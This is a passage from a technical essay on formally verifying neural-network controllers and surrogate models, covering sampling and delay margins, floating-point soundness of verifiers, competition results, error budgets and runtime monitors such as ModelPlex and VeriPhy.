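*A Sampling Theorem for Exact Identification of Continuous-time Nonlinear Dynamical Systems* (Zeng, Yue and colleagues, 2022) calls this problem system aliasing and illustrates it with a rotating rod photographed at regular intervals. A rod that turns 240 degrees clockwise between photographs looks the same as one that turns 120 degrees counterclockwise. For a class of nonlinear systems, the paper derives a critical sampling period below which two candidate systems can't produce the same samples. For the weight, this means sampling more than twice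 per swing. Using the rule requires already knowing how fast the fastest motion is. More data at the same rate won't prevent aliasing because, as *Systems Aliasing in Dynamic Network Reconstruction* (2016) explains for linear systems, it depends only on the dynamics and the sampling period.

A surrogate that predicts the rate of change instead of the next state lets a tool follow the motion between samples, but it is still trained on samples. Krishnapriyan, Queiruga and colleagues (*Learning Continuous Models for Continuous Physics*, 2022) trained two such networks on an oscillator with a period of about 6.3 seconds, sampled every 0.1 seconds. The first used Euler's method, which multiplies the rate of change by the time step and adds the result to the state. It was very accurate for steps of 0.1 seconds but much less accurate for longer or shorter ones. The second used a more accurate integration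 method, and its error fell and then levelled off as the steps became smaller.

The first network had learned to cancel the error of Euler's method. Euler steps make an oscillator's swings grow, so the network that best fits the samples includes damping that the real oscillator doesn't have. Integrating this network in very small steps makes the swings shrink by about 27% per cycle. A reachability tool that integrates in small steps, as DiffReach does, would prove that the oscillator settles down, even though the real one keeps swinging.

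Krishnapriyan and colleagues recommend running a trained network with smaller and smaller time steps and checking that its error stays close to the error at the time step used in training. A network that passes has learned some continuous motion, though not necessarily the true one. If the only data were the photographs of the rod, a network that turned it the wrong way would pass. *Learning to evolve by matching velocities* (2026) proves that a learned model keeps a chosen accuracy for every time step below some threshold. But the error bound includes the difference between the true and learned trajectories in continuous time, which samples alone can't determine.

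### A margin for the time between samples

A limit on speed solves the problem. Let q be the plant's distance from the unsafe set, and suppose that q can't change faster than c. If one sample gives q₀ and the next, T seconds later, gives q₁, then at time t in between

q(t) ≥ q₀ − ct and q(t) ≥ q₁ − c(T − t).

So q(t) is at least the average of the two right-hand sides, (q₀ + q₁)/2 − cT/2, which means it can dip at most cT/2 below the lower sample. A robot that moves at up to 2 metres per second, with samples every 0.1 seconds, gets at most 10 centimetres closer to the wall than the samples show. Engineers can account for this in a proof by enlarging the unsafe set by cT/2 on every side. For the weight on the spring, starting at +1 metre, the top speed is 2π metres per second and the margin is more than 3 metres, so the false proof fails.

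Like the Lipschitz constants discussed earlier, c must come from a source other than the samples, such as a motor's top speed. Estimating the weight's speed from its sampled positions would give zero.

Much of the research on this problem uses barrier functions. A barrier function is positive at safe states and zero on the boundary, and the controller must make it fall more slowly the closer it gets to zero. If the controller does this at every moment, the function never becomes negative. A digital controller, however, computes a command from one sample and then holds it while the state keeps changing.

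In *Zero-Order Control Barrier Functions for Sampled-Data Systems* (Tan, Daş and colleagues, 2024), the controller predicts the barrier function's value at the next sample and chooses a command that keeps it above a margin. The margin is the fastest rate at which the function can change, multiplied by T. This is twice cT/2 because it relies only on the later sample. Here the function may depend on the command as well as the state, as a limit for preventing rollovers does, so it can jump when the command changes. The earlier sample is then a poor guide to the period that follows. If a surrogate makes the prediction, the margin also has to cover the surrogate's error.

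Some researchers think such margins are often unnecessary. Taylor, Dorobantu and colleagues (2022), in *Safety of Sampled-Data Systems with Control Barrier Functions*, require safety only at the samples and argue that, at high sampling rates, violations between them "can be inconsequential" and perhaps too small to detect. They point out that guarantees between samples usually depend on constants that are hard to estimate, and that overestimating them makes the controller very cautious. Faster sampling reduces the caution, but it may be impractical or excite vibrations that the model leaves out.

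Bahati, Ong and Ames (2023), in *Sample-and-Hold Safety with Control Barrier Functions*, take the opposite view, that violations "no matter how small" may be catastrophic. (Ames is an author of both papers.) They treat the movement since the last sample as a disturbance, bound how large it can become before the next sample, and adjust the command to compensate. In their cruise-control simulation, a car that started on the boundary of the safe set left the set under the ordinary controller, regardless of the sampling frequency. With the adjusted controller, the car stayed inside even at low frequencies.

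Who is right depends on what lies just beyond the boundary. At 1,000 samples a second, a robot that moves at up to 2 metres per second can go at most 1 millimetre past the boundary and back between samples. That matters if the boundary is the wall itself, but not if the engineers drew it 10 centimetres from the wall. Taylor and colleagues guarantee that, for any violation an engineer is willing to tolerate, some sampling rate is high enough to stay within it. But an engineer whose machine runs at 50 samples a second needs to know how large the violation can be at that rate. With a speed limit c and a time T between samples, it is at most cT/2, a bound so simple that there is little reason to leave it out of the proof.

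### Late commands and uneven periods

Delay can make a stable loop unstable, as it did with Liu and colleagues' robot arm. Take once more the plant whose next state is 1.1x + u, this time with the controller u = −1.1x, which brings any state to 0 in one step. If each command arrives one period late, the next state is 1.1 times the current state minus 1.1 times the previous one. Starting from 1, with no command in the first period, the states are approximately

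1, 1.1, 0.11, −1.09, −1.32, −0.25, 1.17, 1.57, …

and the swings keep growing. The gentler controller u = −0.2x tolerates the same delay without difficulty.

A proof can treat a late command as an actuator error, but then *a* has to be at least the largest change in the command over the delay. This works for controllers that change their commands slowly, but in the example above the command changes by more than 1 between some periods. The alternative is to extend the state with the commands that haven't yet taken effect. The induction then works as before, with more variables.

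Real delays are often a substantial part of a control period. *Bridging the Sim-to-Real Gap in Parallel-Link Leg Mechanisms via Simulator-Side Dynamics Normalization* (2026) reports a command delay of 3 milliseconds on a robot leg whose controller updates every 18 milliseconds, so the motors still follow the previous command for a sixth of each period. *High-Performance Reinforcement Learning on Spot* (2025) measured message delays to the four-legged robot Spot and used a single delay of 5 milliseconds in simulation. A representative value is fine for training a controller, but a proof needs the longest delay that can occur. It must also include sensing delays, since a controller that acts on old readings sends outdated commands even if the motors respond immediately.

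If the delay is known, the controller can compensate for it. Singletary, Chen and Ames (2020) describe such a controller in *Control Barrier Functions for Sampled-Data Systems with Input Delays*. It stores the commands that haven't yet taken effect, runs its model forward through them to predict the state at which the new command will start to act, and chooses a command that is safe in that state. They tested their safety conditions on a simulated Segway that had to stay within half a metre of a fixed point. The ordinary condition succeeded with 40 updates a second but failed with 20, and also failed with a delay of 30 milliseconds. A robust condition, which allows for errors in the state, kept the Segway in range.

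Their theorem assumes that the model is accurate, or that its prediction error stays within a known set. With a surrogate, the prediction error grows as described earlier, and feedback can't reduce it because the stored commands are fixed. If the plant alone has L = 1.1 and the delay lasts three periods, the predicted state can be wrong by up to e(1 + 1.1 + 1.21), or 3.31e. This error adds to s in premise 3 because the controller now acts on the predicted state. The machine must also start in a state from which it will stay safe until the first command takes effect.

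The control period can also vary in length, which engineers call jitter. Teuber and colleagues make T an upper limit, so their proofs cover every shorter period. *Constructive Hybrid Games* (2020) also treats timing as a game, in which an opponent picks the length of each period between T/2 and T. The controller must eventually get a car to its destination without letting it go past. The lower limit matters for reaching the destination, because an opponent who could choose ever shorter periods could stop the car from making progress.

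A surrogate that predicts the next state has a fixed T built in. If it predicts the state after 0.1 seconds and the next update comes after 0.105, the plant has an extra 5 milliseconds to move. At up to 2 metres per second, this adds as much as 1 centimetre to the position error in e. If the computer misses an update, the extra movement can be 20 centimetres. The velocity error needs a similar allowance, based on a limit on acceleration. Updating early can also be unsafe, since the surrogate for the weight on the spring was exact after one second but as wrong as it could be after half a second.

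### Faster control is harder to verify

Running the controller faster shortens the time between samples and usually improves control, but it makes verification harder. ArjomandBigdeli and colleagues demonstrated this on the taxiing aircraft, with a network generating the camera images. When the controller updated the steering once a second, they found that the aircraft would stay on the runway from 90% of the state space. The figure fell to 89% at 2 updates a second, 76% at 10, and zero at 100.

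The reason lies in the analysis, which divides the state space into 128 intervals along each axis, making each cell more than 15 centimetres wide. After every step, the tool assumes that the aircraft could be anywhere in any cell it may have entered. At 100 updates a second, the aircraft moves at most 5 centimetres per step, but from near the edge of one cell it can cross into the next. The tool then assumes that it could already be at the far edge of that cell, where it could cross again on the next step. The computed set can therefore spread by a whole cell every hundredth of a second, which is more than 15 metres per second, although the aircraft taxis at 5.

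ArjomandBigdeli and colleagues avoid this by treating the controller as if it acted continuously. Around each cell, they replace the network with a linear function plus an allowance for the approximation error. The loop then becomes a differential equation, which a reachability tool can track for longer before rounding the result to whole cells. This raised the verified share to 84%.

However, they derived the allowances from sampled points. They tried to confirm them with the verifiers α,β-CROWN and nnenum, but about 80% of the cells remained undecided, even with up to 12 hours for α,β-CROWN. In a few of the other cells, the true difference was about 5% larger than the allowance. After they enlarged every allowance by 10%, the share was 83%, but that figure still depends on sampling for most cells.

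Real controllers don't act continuously either, so the result applies to them only with an added allowance for movement between updates, such as the one Bahati and colleagues compute. ArjomandBigdeli and colleagues note that real update rates fluctuate and leave variable rates to future work.

*Continuous-time Data-driven Barrier Certificate Synthesis* (2025) trains a barrier function directly on a finite number of recorded trajectories, without a surrogate. Samples give only the function's average slope between two moments, but safety depends on its steepest slope at any moment. The paper bounds the difference between the two, so that a good enough result on the samples also holds for the continuous trajectories. It doesn't yet cover designing a controller together with the barrier function.

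For loops with a neural controller, Shen and Chou's DiffReach computes sets that contain the state at every moment of the control interval, including between updates. It does this by adding the held command to the state as a variable whose rate of change is zero. Their test with six quadrotors used 50 updates a second but lasted only two seconds, whereas the aircraft analysis covers the whole runway for an unlimited time. The method also needs a model that gives the state's rate of change. DiffReach's planner for pushing blocks instead uses a network that predicts one step ahead, so a plan that passes its check is guaranteed to be safe only at the samples, unless somebody adds a margin such as cT/2.

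## Is the computation right? The verifier and the deployed code

One program, the verifier, produces the surrogate proof, and the proof concerns another program, the controller. Premise 6 is that both programs compute what people think they compute, which raises three questions. Would the verifier's method be correct if it calculated with exact real numbers? Is it still correct with the rounded numbers that computers use? Does the controller on the machine compute the same function as the controller in the proof?

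### When 1 disappears

Computers usually store real numbers in floating point, which keeps a fixed number of significant digits. Double precision keeps 53 binary digits, so it can represent every whole number up to 2^53 (about 9 quadrillion), but just above that only every second one. The sum 2^53 + 1 falls halfway between two representable numbers, and the usual rule rounds it back to 2^53. Szász, Bánhelyi and Jelasity (2025), in *No Soundness in the Real World*, use this to show that the order of operations matters:

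(2^53 + 1) − 2^53 = 0, but (2^53 − 2^53) + 1 = 1.

Single precision, with 24 digits, loses the 1 already at 2^24, or about 17 million.

A neuron adds up many products, and the order of addition depends on the software library, the processor, and how many inputs the network handles at once. On parallel hardware, the order can change from run to run. This affected the yearly competition for neural network verifiers in 2025. Kaulen, Ladner and colleagues (2025) report in *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)* that some inputs violated a specification on one computer and satisfied it on another.

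A verifier can account for rounding errors in its own arithmetic by rounding outward, with every lower bound rounded down and every upper bound rounded up. In the first order above, 2^53 + 1 becomes the interval [2^53, 2^53 + 2], and subtracting 2^53 leaves [0, 2], which contains both the exact answer, 1, and the computer's answer, 0. In the second order every step is exact, so the interval is the single point 1. That interval is correct for real numbers, but a controller that adds in the first order outputs 0, which lies outside it.

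Szász and colleagues call a verifier theoretically sound if it bounds the network's output in exact arithmetic, and practically sound if it bounds the deployed network's output. They prove that interval arithmetic with outward rounding is practically sound when it uses the deployed program's precision and order of operations, and that it can fail to be practically sound when that order is unknown.

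### What the tools promise

Some verifiers don't aim for soundness, even with exact arithmetic. Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues (2026), in *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)*, reproduce the developers' descriptions of the 13 tools in this year's competition. SobolBox samples a network's outputs, searches for the extremes, and reports "safe" if it finds nothing unsafe. Its developer calls these results "high-confidence but unsound". NNV and its successor n2v use sound set-based methods but also offer conformal prediction, which gives only probabilistic guarantees. Engineers therefore need to record which method produced each verdict.

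The answer to the second question is yes for fewer tools. PyRAT's developers claim floating-point soundness "on CPU", a restriction that their 2025 description didn't include. *Lipschitz-Based Robustness Certification Under Floating-Point Execution* (Murray, 2026) lists α,β-CROWN, Marabou, NeuralSAT, nnenum, CORA and NNV among the tools that assume real arithmetic, both in the network and in their own calculations. Some results described earlier depend on these tools. Marabou produced the certified error bounds between a network and a set of equations, and Lin and colleagues used α,β-CROWN to bound their controllers' commands.

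Outward rounding is rare on graphics processors because the standard matrix routines that PyTorch and JAX call round to the nearest number and can't be set to round up or down. A tool that needs outward rounding has to replace these routines, and its bounds then widen with every operation. GPUPoly, part of the verifier ERAN, replaces them. Murray ran its single-precision mode on five image classifiers. For one classifier, 90% of the test images were both correctly classified and verified, but for each of the other four, at most 0.02% were. With exact arithmetic, the same method would have reached 41% to 74% on those four.

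DiffReach also runs on a graphics processor, and *Parallel Differentiable Reachability for Learning and Planning with Certified Neural Dynamics* describes its sets as sound and certified. The paper defines the interval in a Taylor model as a bound on truncation and higher-order errors. Both come from the mathematical approximation, and rounding adds a separate error. Rounding error hardly matters for a plan that clears the forbidden region by a centimetre, but it could matter for a plan whose set almost touches it.

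The same paper reports that another tool, immrax, returned sets of infinite volume in up to 95% of runs because its numbers overflowed. This is a safe way to fail. Overflow becomes dangerous if the program then subtracts one infinity from another, which produces a special value called "not a number". Testing whether that value is greater than 2.2 returns false, so a carelessly written check would report that the cart is safe.

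### Attacks on verified networks

Jia and Rinard (2020), in *Exploiting Verified Neural Networks via Floating Point Numerical Error*, showed how to exploit rounding errors systematically. They used MIPVerify, which tries to prove that no image within a small distance of a given one gets a different label. They darkened a test image until MIPVerify could only just prove this, and found the nearby image that came closest to being misclassified. Then they changed its pixels at random by about 2 × 10⁻⁷, on a scale from 0 to 1, until rounding errors changed the network's answer. They found such images for each of five ways PyTorch can compute a convolution, without changing the network's weights.

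Jia and Rinard got CROWN, the bounding method that DiffReach uses, to give a wrong result when they could also choose the weights. This supports Murray's classification of the CROWN tools over that of Szász and colleagues, who count them as theoretically sound.

Szász and colleagues planted a neuron that computes sums like 2^53 + 1 − 2^53 in a network that recognises handwritten digits. The neuron's output reveals the precision or the order of addition, and under some conditions it makes the network give wrong answers. One such network, run in PyTorch on a graphics processor, classified 98.11% of the test images correctly in batches of ten, but only 0.11% when it received them one at a time.

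They then tested ten verifier configurations. All ten missed the network that reacts to precision and the one with the hardest ordering trick, although that trick never activated in any of the eight environments they tried. All ten caught the easiest ordering trick. Four caught the intermediate one, which the paper attributes to luck.

A verifier that makes no rounding errors itself can still issue false certificates. Murray attacked a certifier that calculates with exact fractions and whose code has a machine-checked proof. For three ordinarily trained image classifiers, Murray found false certificates only for changes to the image of about 2 × 10⁻⁶ or less, and none at the sizes people usually test. Murray then added a constant of one to four million to every neuron in the last hidden layer and subtracted its effect in the output layer. The two nearly cancel in exact arithmetic but leave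 large rounding errors in single precision. Accuracy fell by less than two percentage points, but the number of certified test images with false certificates rose to 24 (0.25%), 204 (2.5%) and 370 (7.9%) for the three classifiers.

These experiments all used image classifiers, but a controller's neurons also add up products. A company that trains its own controllers has little reason to expect a planted neuron, but Jia and Rinard's warning applies to one that accepts a supplier's network because it passed verification.

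### Ordinary bugs

Verifiers also have bugs unrelated to rounding. The competitions provide some evidence of how often verifiers give wrong answers. A tool gains 10 points for a correct answer and loses 150 for an incorrect one, and when two tools disagree, the one that answered "unsafe" has to supply a counterexample.

In 2025, Kaulen and colleagues counted 55 incorrect results for SobolBox, 5 for NeuralSAT, 2 for CORA and none for the other four tools. Because counterexamples behaved differently on different hardware, they also scored the results with a tolerance of one millionth, which raised the totals to 437 for SobolBox, 20 for CORA, 19 for NNV, 17 for NeuralSAT and 2 for PyRAT. Each tool's increase equals the number of "safe" verdicts it lost. Those verdicts may still have been correct. As Ladner and colleagues point out, a tolerance changes the problem, so one tool may correctly prove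 the original property while another correctly finds a violation of the relaxed one. For 2026, Ladner and colleagues stopped penalising "safe" verdicts because of such borderline counterexamples.

The 2026 totals were 955 for Agate, 94 for NeuralSAT, 58 for nnenum, 27 for four smaller or lower-scoring entries combined, and 1 for α,β-CROWN. These totals include invalid and missing counterexamples, so they are upper limits on the number of false "safe" verdicts. Agate's developer attributes its total to a last-minute bug that corrupted its counterexamples, which would not produce false "safe" verdicts.

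On most benchmarks, nobody would notice if every tool wrongly answered "safe". Two benchmarks address this. SAT ReLU encodes 100 logic formulas, 50 of them known to have a solution, as networks. SoundnessBench contains hidden counterexamples that ordinary searches tend to miss. On its 60 problems, α,β-CROWN got 14 "safe" verdicts and 45 counterexamples right. It received one penalty, its only one in the regular competition, while NeuralSAT received eight. CORA also proved 14 problems safe and left the rest undecided, as a sound tool should when it can't find the answer.

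The runner-up, vibecheck, was written by the AI coding tool Claude Code over two months, under the direction of two researchers. It solved 3,108 problems in the regular competition, compared with 3,164 for α,β-CROWN, and had no incorrect results.

In the LSNC-ReLU benchmark, the surrogate is a small network that approximates the equations of a quadrotor moving in a vertical plane, and the tools have to check that a neural controller stabilises it. α,β-CROWN and vibecheck each proved 68 of the 80 properties and found counterexamples to the other 12. No other tool proved any. Running a second verifier is a useful check on a surrogate proof, but few other tools may be able to prove the same property, and two tools that use similar methods may share a mistake.

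Verifiers may also interpret the specification differently. The competition's older file format had no precisely defined syntax, so each team wrote its own parser, and the parsers accepted slightly different files. The new version has a formal grammar.

A simpler check is to simulate the controller and surrogate from many random starting states and see whether the results fall inside the computed sets. A result well outside them means there is a bug. ACT, one of the competing tools, has such a check built in. Passing the check doesn't show that there are no bugs, and the check would probably miss a planted neuron if the simulation used the same arithmetic as the verifier.

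### The controller is deployed and the surrogate usually isn't

The machine runs the controller, so the controller's exact arithmetic matters. Suppose the proof is about π and the deployed program computes a slightly different function. If their outputs differ by at most r for every reading the controller may receive, adding r to the actuator allowance a makes the inclusion theorem cover the deployed program. Without such a bound, the proof applies only to π, not to the deployed program.

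The plant, however, moves according to physics rather than by computing the surrogate, and e already covers the difference between its motion and the surrogate's prediction. The surrogate isn't deployed, so it has no run-time rounding errors that could endanger anyone. The error bound and the proof only have to be about the same function.

The surrogate whose error e is measured can easily differ from the one in the proof. Engineers might measure e by running the surrogate in single precision on a graphics processor, while the proof concerns the same network in exact arithmetic. They then have to add the largest difference between the two versions to e, or repeat the measurement in higher precision, which is easy because the surrogate doesn't have to run in real time. Larger mismatches are more worrying. If the training code rescales the surrogate's inputs and the exported file leaves this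 step out, the verifier analyses a different function. Katz and colleagues verified a smaller imitation of their image generator, so an error measured on the original wouldn't apply to the network they verified.

This gives engineers more freedom with the surrogate than with the controller. They can round the surrogate's weights or replace functions that are hard to verify, and then measure e for the new version. LSNC-ReLU uses a surrogate with only ReLU nonlinearities, so the verifier doesn't have to handle the sines and cosines in the quadrotor's equations. If engineers change the controller, they also have to deploy the changed version on the machine. The colour result in *Stochastic World Models* would apply to a real car only if the car drove with the less accurate replacement perception network.

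Some machines do run the surrogate. DiffReach's planner uses it to choose pushes. Rounding may change which push it chooses, but this is harmless in itself because the planner computes a reachable set for whichever plan it picks. However, the safety check then also runs on the robot, and it must be correct every time despite rounding. A controller that uses a model to compensate for delay, like the one by Singletary and colleagues, includes the model in its program, so the model's arithmetic matters as much as the rest of the program's.

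### Remedies and their costs

One remedy is to bound the rounding error directly. Murray builds on a standard result about sums of n products. If each operation has a relative error of at most u, the computed sum differs from the exact one by at most

nu/(1 − nu) × (the sum of the products' absolute values),

provided that nu is below 1 and no number becomes too large or too small for the format. In single precision u is 2^−24. For a neuron with 256 inputs whose products have absolute values adding up to 10, the error is at most about 0.00015. In half precision u is 2^−11, and the bound for the same neuron is about 1.4.

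This bound holds for any order of addition, so it also covers the planted neurons. For 2^24 + 1 − 2^24 in single precision, n is 3, the absolute values sum to about 2^25, and the bound is about 6. The analysis therefore allows any output between −5 and 7, including both 0 and 1. The bound doesn't cover methods that calculate different products, such as the fast Winograd algorithm for convolutions.

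A network computed in floating point has no Lipschitz constant, because rounding can shift its output by a fixed amount however close two inputs are. Murray therefore uses the exact network's constant and separately bounds the effect of rounding for every input within the allowed distance. The resulting certifier rejected all the false certificates found earlier. For single-precision networks, allowing for rounding reduced the share of certified test images from 95.74% to 95.50% on the digit data set MNIST, but from 46.12% to 18.90% on the photographs of CIFAR-10. Using measurements from a double-precision run raised the CIFAR-10 share to 32.95%. In double precision, allowing for rounding did not reduce the share of certified images, while in half precision the method certified none.

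Murray checked the theory in the proof assistant Rocq, but the certifier is about 2,000 lines of unverified Python. The method certifies classifiers, so a control engineer would need only the part that bounds the output's rounding error, and would use that bound as the value of r.

A second remedy is to have the verifier write out a proof that a simpler program can check. Anyone can check a counterexample by running the network, but a "safe" verdict comes with no such evidence. For the cart from the toy example, the verifier would have to show that the next position, x + 0.5u, is at most 2. It knows that u ≤ 1 − 0.5x and x ≤ 2. Its certificate could consist of two multipliers, 0.5 for the first inequality and 0.75 for the second:

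x + 0.5u − 2 = 0.5(u + 0.5x − 1) + 0.75(x − 2).

Both brackets on the right are at most 0, so the left side is too. The checker has to confirm, in exact fractions, that this equation holds and that the line lies above the ReLU. It doesn't matter how the verifier found the multipliers or whether it made rounding errors in doing so.

A certificate for a large network can be very long because it has to cover every layer and every piece into which the verifier split the starting set. Computing with exact fractions is also slow. One step of the exact certifier that Murray attacked took tens of hours for the CIFAR-10 network, compared with 19.5 seconds for a double-precision version that tracks its rounding error. Both competition reports describe mandatory proofs of "safe" verdicts as a longer-term goal. Even if proofs were required, a certificate about the exact network wouldn't show that the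 deployed code computes the same function.

Fixed-point arithmetic addresses that last problem. The program stores each number as a whole number of small units, for example 1/65,536. Whole numbers add exactly, so the order of addition no longer matters unless a sum overflows. Only the products need rounding, each by at most half a unit. A neuron with 256 inputs is then off by at most 128 units, or about 0.002, plus the effect of rounding its weights and inputs. Szász and colleagues mention fixed-point networks with bounded error as a route to practical soundness. But engineers have to prove in advance that no intermediate result exceeds the available range, and they lose floating point's ability to represent very large and very small numbers together. The error bound can be included in r, or in the command error that Teuber and colleagues' game allows.

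Engineers who keep floating point can still make the third question much easier to answer by running the controller on one processor core with a fixed order of operations, compiler and library. The verifier can then follow the same order. This is realistic for a controller with a few hundred neurons, but much less so for a large vision network on a graphics processor.

### Is rounding too small to matter?

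Many engineers would reply that rounding errors are negligible next to model errors. For the cart, they are clearly right. Near 2 metres, single precision rounds a position by about a ten-millionth of a metre, while the surrogate's error was up to 5 centimetres. Feedback doesn't change the comparison much, because an error in the predicted state grows in the same way whatever caused it. Murray also looked for false certificates at ordinary distances in ordinarily trained networks and found none, which supports this view.

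But the reply assumes that the proof includes a model error e. A proof about the surrogate alone has no such term to absorb rounding errors, so if the computed set only just misses the unsafe region, even a tiny error can make the verdict wrong.

Rounding errors can also be large without an attacker. Suppose a drone's software stores its position as a distance from the centre of the Earth, about 6.4 million metres. At that size, neighbouring single-precision numbers are half a metre apart, so storing the position can shift it by up to 25 centimetres. Measuring from the take-off point solves the problem.

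In other controllers, a tiny error can have a large effect. The competition includes ACAS Xu, a family of networks that advise aircraft on how to turn to avoid a collision. Each network computes five scores, and the system gives the advice with the lowest score. If two scores are almost equal, rounding can change "turn left" into "turn right", a change that no small value of r covers. The proof therefore has to allow for every piece of advice whose score is within rounding error of the lowest.

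Bugs aren't subject to the argument at all, since nothing limits the size of the error they cause.

Where rounding error is negligible, showing this takes little computation. Murray's main calculation took between 5.5 and 192 seconds per network on a laptop, for networks with at least 216,000 parameters. The ACAS Xu networks are much smaller, with about 13,000 parameters each. If the bound on rounding error is a thousandth of the existing allowance, engineers can add it to that allowance and do nothing more about rounding.

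## Putting the premises together, and checking them in operation

A vehicle drives towards a wall and must stay at least 0.8 metres from it. Every run starts between 3 and 4 metres from the wall. Every 0.2 seconds, the vehicle's controller reads the distance d to the wall, in metres, and commands a speed of 0.5(d − 1) metres per second. The vehicle therefore slows as it approaches and should come to rest 1 metre away.

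Suppose the surrogate has learned that the vehicle moves at exactly the commanded speed. Let z = d − 1 be the distance still to go. In one step z shrinks by 0.2 × 0.5z, so its next value is 0.9z. Therefore z never becomes negative, which proves that the surrogate keeps a margin of at least 0.20 metres for any number of steps. That margin has to be large enough to cover the error from everything the surrogate leaves out.

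### The budget

Suppose engineers have found that the sensor's error is at most 0.05 metres, the motor's 0.02 metres per second, and the surrogate's 0.005 metres per step. In the worst case, each error pushes the vehicle closer to the wall at every step. For example, a reading that is 0.05 metres too high raises the command by 0.025 metres per second, which moves the vehicle an extra 0.005 metres.

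Feedback removes a tenth of the accumulated error at each step, so L = 0.9, and a constant push of p per step accumulates to at most p/(1 − 0.9) = 10p. Near the wall, the vehicle moves at most 0.3 metres per second, so the between-sample bound cT/2 adds another 0.03 metres.

| Allowance | Push per step | Cost |
|---|---|---|
| Sensor error, 0.05 m | 0.005 m | 0.05 m |
| Actuator error, 0.02 m/s | 0.004 m | 0.04 m |
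| Model error, 0.005 m per step | 0.005 m | 0.05 m |
| Movement between samples | | 0.03 m |
| Total | | 0.17 m |

The total is below 0.20 metres, so the vehicle never gets closer than 0.83 metres and the claim stands.

Suppose further tests reveal a model error of 0.010 metres per step. Its contribution doubles to 0.10 metres, the total rises to 0.22 metres, and the claim fails, although the surrogate proof is unchanged. The vehicle may still be safe, since the total is for the case where every error takes its worst value in the same direction at every step. But the engineers can no longer show that it is. The simplest fix is to have the controller stop at 1.05 metres, which adds 0.05 metres to the margin.

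The horizon also matters, because errors take time to build up. With the doubled model error and a start at 3 metres, the bound on the distance first drops below 0.8 metres after 9 seconds, so a claim about only the first five seconds would still hold.

The budget also depends on the vehicle being able to reverse. If errors carry it past the 1-metre mark, the command becomes negative, and in the worst case the motors apply about −0.12 metres per second. Tests that only drove the vehicle forwards don't support the bounds for negative commands. A vehicle without a reverse gear would creep into the wall, like the robot with the flawed rule that Teuber and colleagues analysed.

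### Premises that hold with some probability

The table treats each bound as certain, but the evidence often supports only a probability. Suppose the sensor bound holds throughout a run with probability 99%, the actuator bound with 99.5%, and the model bound with 98%. By the union bound, the chance that at least one fails is at most the sum of the separate failure chances, 1% + 0.5% + 2% = 3.5%, however the failures are related. All three bounds therefore hold throughout a run with probability at least 96.5%.

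Multiplying the three probabilities gives 96.53%, but this is correct only if the failures are independent. Assuming independence gains just 0.03 percentage points over the union bound here, so the assumption is hardly worth defending. It matters more when confidence is low. For two premises at 70% each, the product is 49%, while the union bound guarantees only 40%.

Failures often have a common cause. Rain can break the model premise by making the ground slippery, and it can also disturb the distance sensor. Suppose it rains in 2% of runs, and that both premises fail in the rain and hold otherwise. Multiplying their individual probabilities gives 96.04%, but both premises hold together in 98% of runs. For a claim that needs every premise, a shared cause like this makes the product too low, which is an error on the safe side.

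Assuming that failures are independent is dangerous when the claim needs only one of several things to work. Suppose two sensors each fail in 2% of runs. If the failures were independent, both sensors would fail together in 0.04% of runs, but if rain causes all the failures and disables both sensors at once, they fail together in 2% of runs, which is fifty times as often. A failure rate averaged over all weather is also of little use to somebody about to start the vehicle in the rain.

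### Confidence composition

Ruchkin and colleagues first verify the control loop under explicit assumptions. They then build a monitor for each assumption, a program that runs while the machine is running and uses the observations so far to estimate the probability that the assumption holds. They calibrate each monitor on recorded data, so that an assumption holds in about 80% of the cases where its monitor outputs 0.8. Finally, they combine the outputs into a single confidence value, for instance by multiplying them.

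They prove error bounds for products of two monitors under simplifying conditions, including a form of independence between the assumptions. They describe independence as conservative unless the assumptions share a cause of failure. The rain example suggests the opposite for claims that need both assumptions, because a cause that breaks both at once makes the product too conservative.

Their first theorem gives an upper bound on the probability that a real run is safe when it falls outside the verified set, meaning that the model and assumptions together don't allow it. If a run that the model doesn't allow is safe with probability at most p, and a run that the model allows but that violates the assumptions is safe with probability at most q, then a run outside the verified set is safe with probability at most p + q.

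So the theorem limits how often a run is safe even though an assumption fails, not how often accidents happen. A small p + q means that a failed assumption usually leads to a real failure, so alarms are seldom false. Another theorem limits the dangerous error of overstating safety. If the assumptions are sufficient for the proof, the combined monitor overstates the chance of safety by no more than it overstates the chance that the assumptions hold.

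A generous margin makes the machine safer, but it also makes p + q larger and the assumption monitors worse at predicting accidents. For example, if the vehicle's model error were 0.006 metres per step, the model premise would be false, but the total loss of margin would be 0.18 metres and every run would still be safe.

Both case studies are simulations. In Mountain Car, the car has to reach the top of the hill within 110 steps. One assumption concerns its starting position and sensor noise. The other is that the car moves as the model predicts for the gentler of two hills, but the simulation sometimes uses the steeper one. In the second study, an underwater vehicle has to stay between 10 and 50 metres from a pipeline, and a fin has a 33% chance of sticking, which limits how sharply the vehicle can turn.

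When the assumptions failed, 18% of the car's runs and 6% of the underwater vehicle's were still safe. Ruchkin and colleagues also measured how often a monitor gives a randomly chosen safe case higher confidence than a randomly chosen unsafe one, where guessing would score 0.5. For the car, the product of the two monitors' confidences scored 0.78, while the separate monitors scored 0.70 and 0.67. For the underwater vehicle, the product scored 0.82, and the separate monitors scored 0.80 and 0.66. A method that learned from joint recordings of both monitors scored 0.92 on the underwater vehicle.

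The product was sometimes overconfident. When the researchers sorted its outputs into ten bands, the average confidence in the worst band exceeded the actual frequency of safe outcomes by about 0.18 in both studies. Penalising overconfidence during calibration fixed this for the underwater vehicle but not for the car. The researchers suggest using the method as "an early warning rather than a final arbiter of safety", which fits these results.

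### ModelPlex and VeriPhy

ModelPlex, a method built into the theorem prover KeYmaera X, produces a yes-or-no check instead of a probability. It starts from a safety proof about a model and derives a formula that relates the variables' old values to their new ones. If the machine's latest change in state satisfies the formula, the model allows that change and the safety proof applies to it.

Bohrer, Tan and colleagues (2018), in *VeriPhy*, give the example of a robot in a corridor, with top speed V and at most T seconds between control decisions. The controller may choose any speed up to V if the nearest obstacle is at least VT away, and must otherwise stop. The resulting check on a commanded speed v is essentially

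(d ≥ VT and 0 ≤ v ≤ V) or v = 0.

If a command fails the check, the program replaces it with a fallback, here a stop. A second check, the plant monitor, tests whether the sensed motion is consistent with the top speed V. Nobody has to verify the original controller, so it can be a neural network of any size.

VeriPhy turns these checks into machine code, and a chain of proofs links the model to the executable program. The program calculates with intervals that account for rounding and can use the fallback if rounding leaves a check uncertain. This settles much of premise 6 (computation) for the program that guards the controller. Bohrer and colleagues still have to trust the cores of two theorem provers, a small parser, the solver for real arithmetic, and the separation of the guard's memory from the controller's. They also ran the program on a commercial robot.

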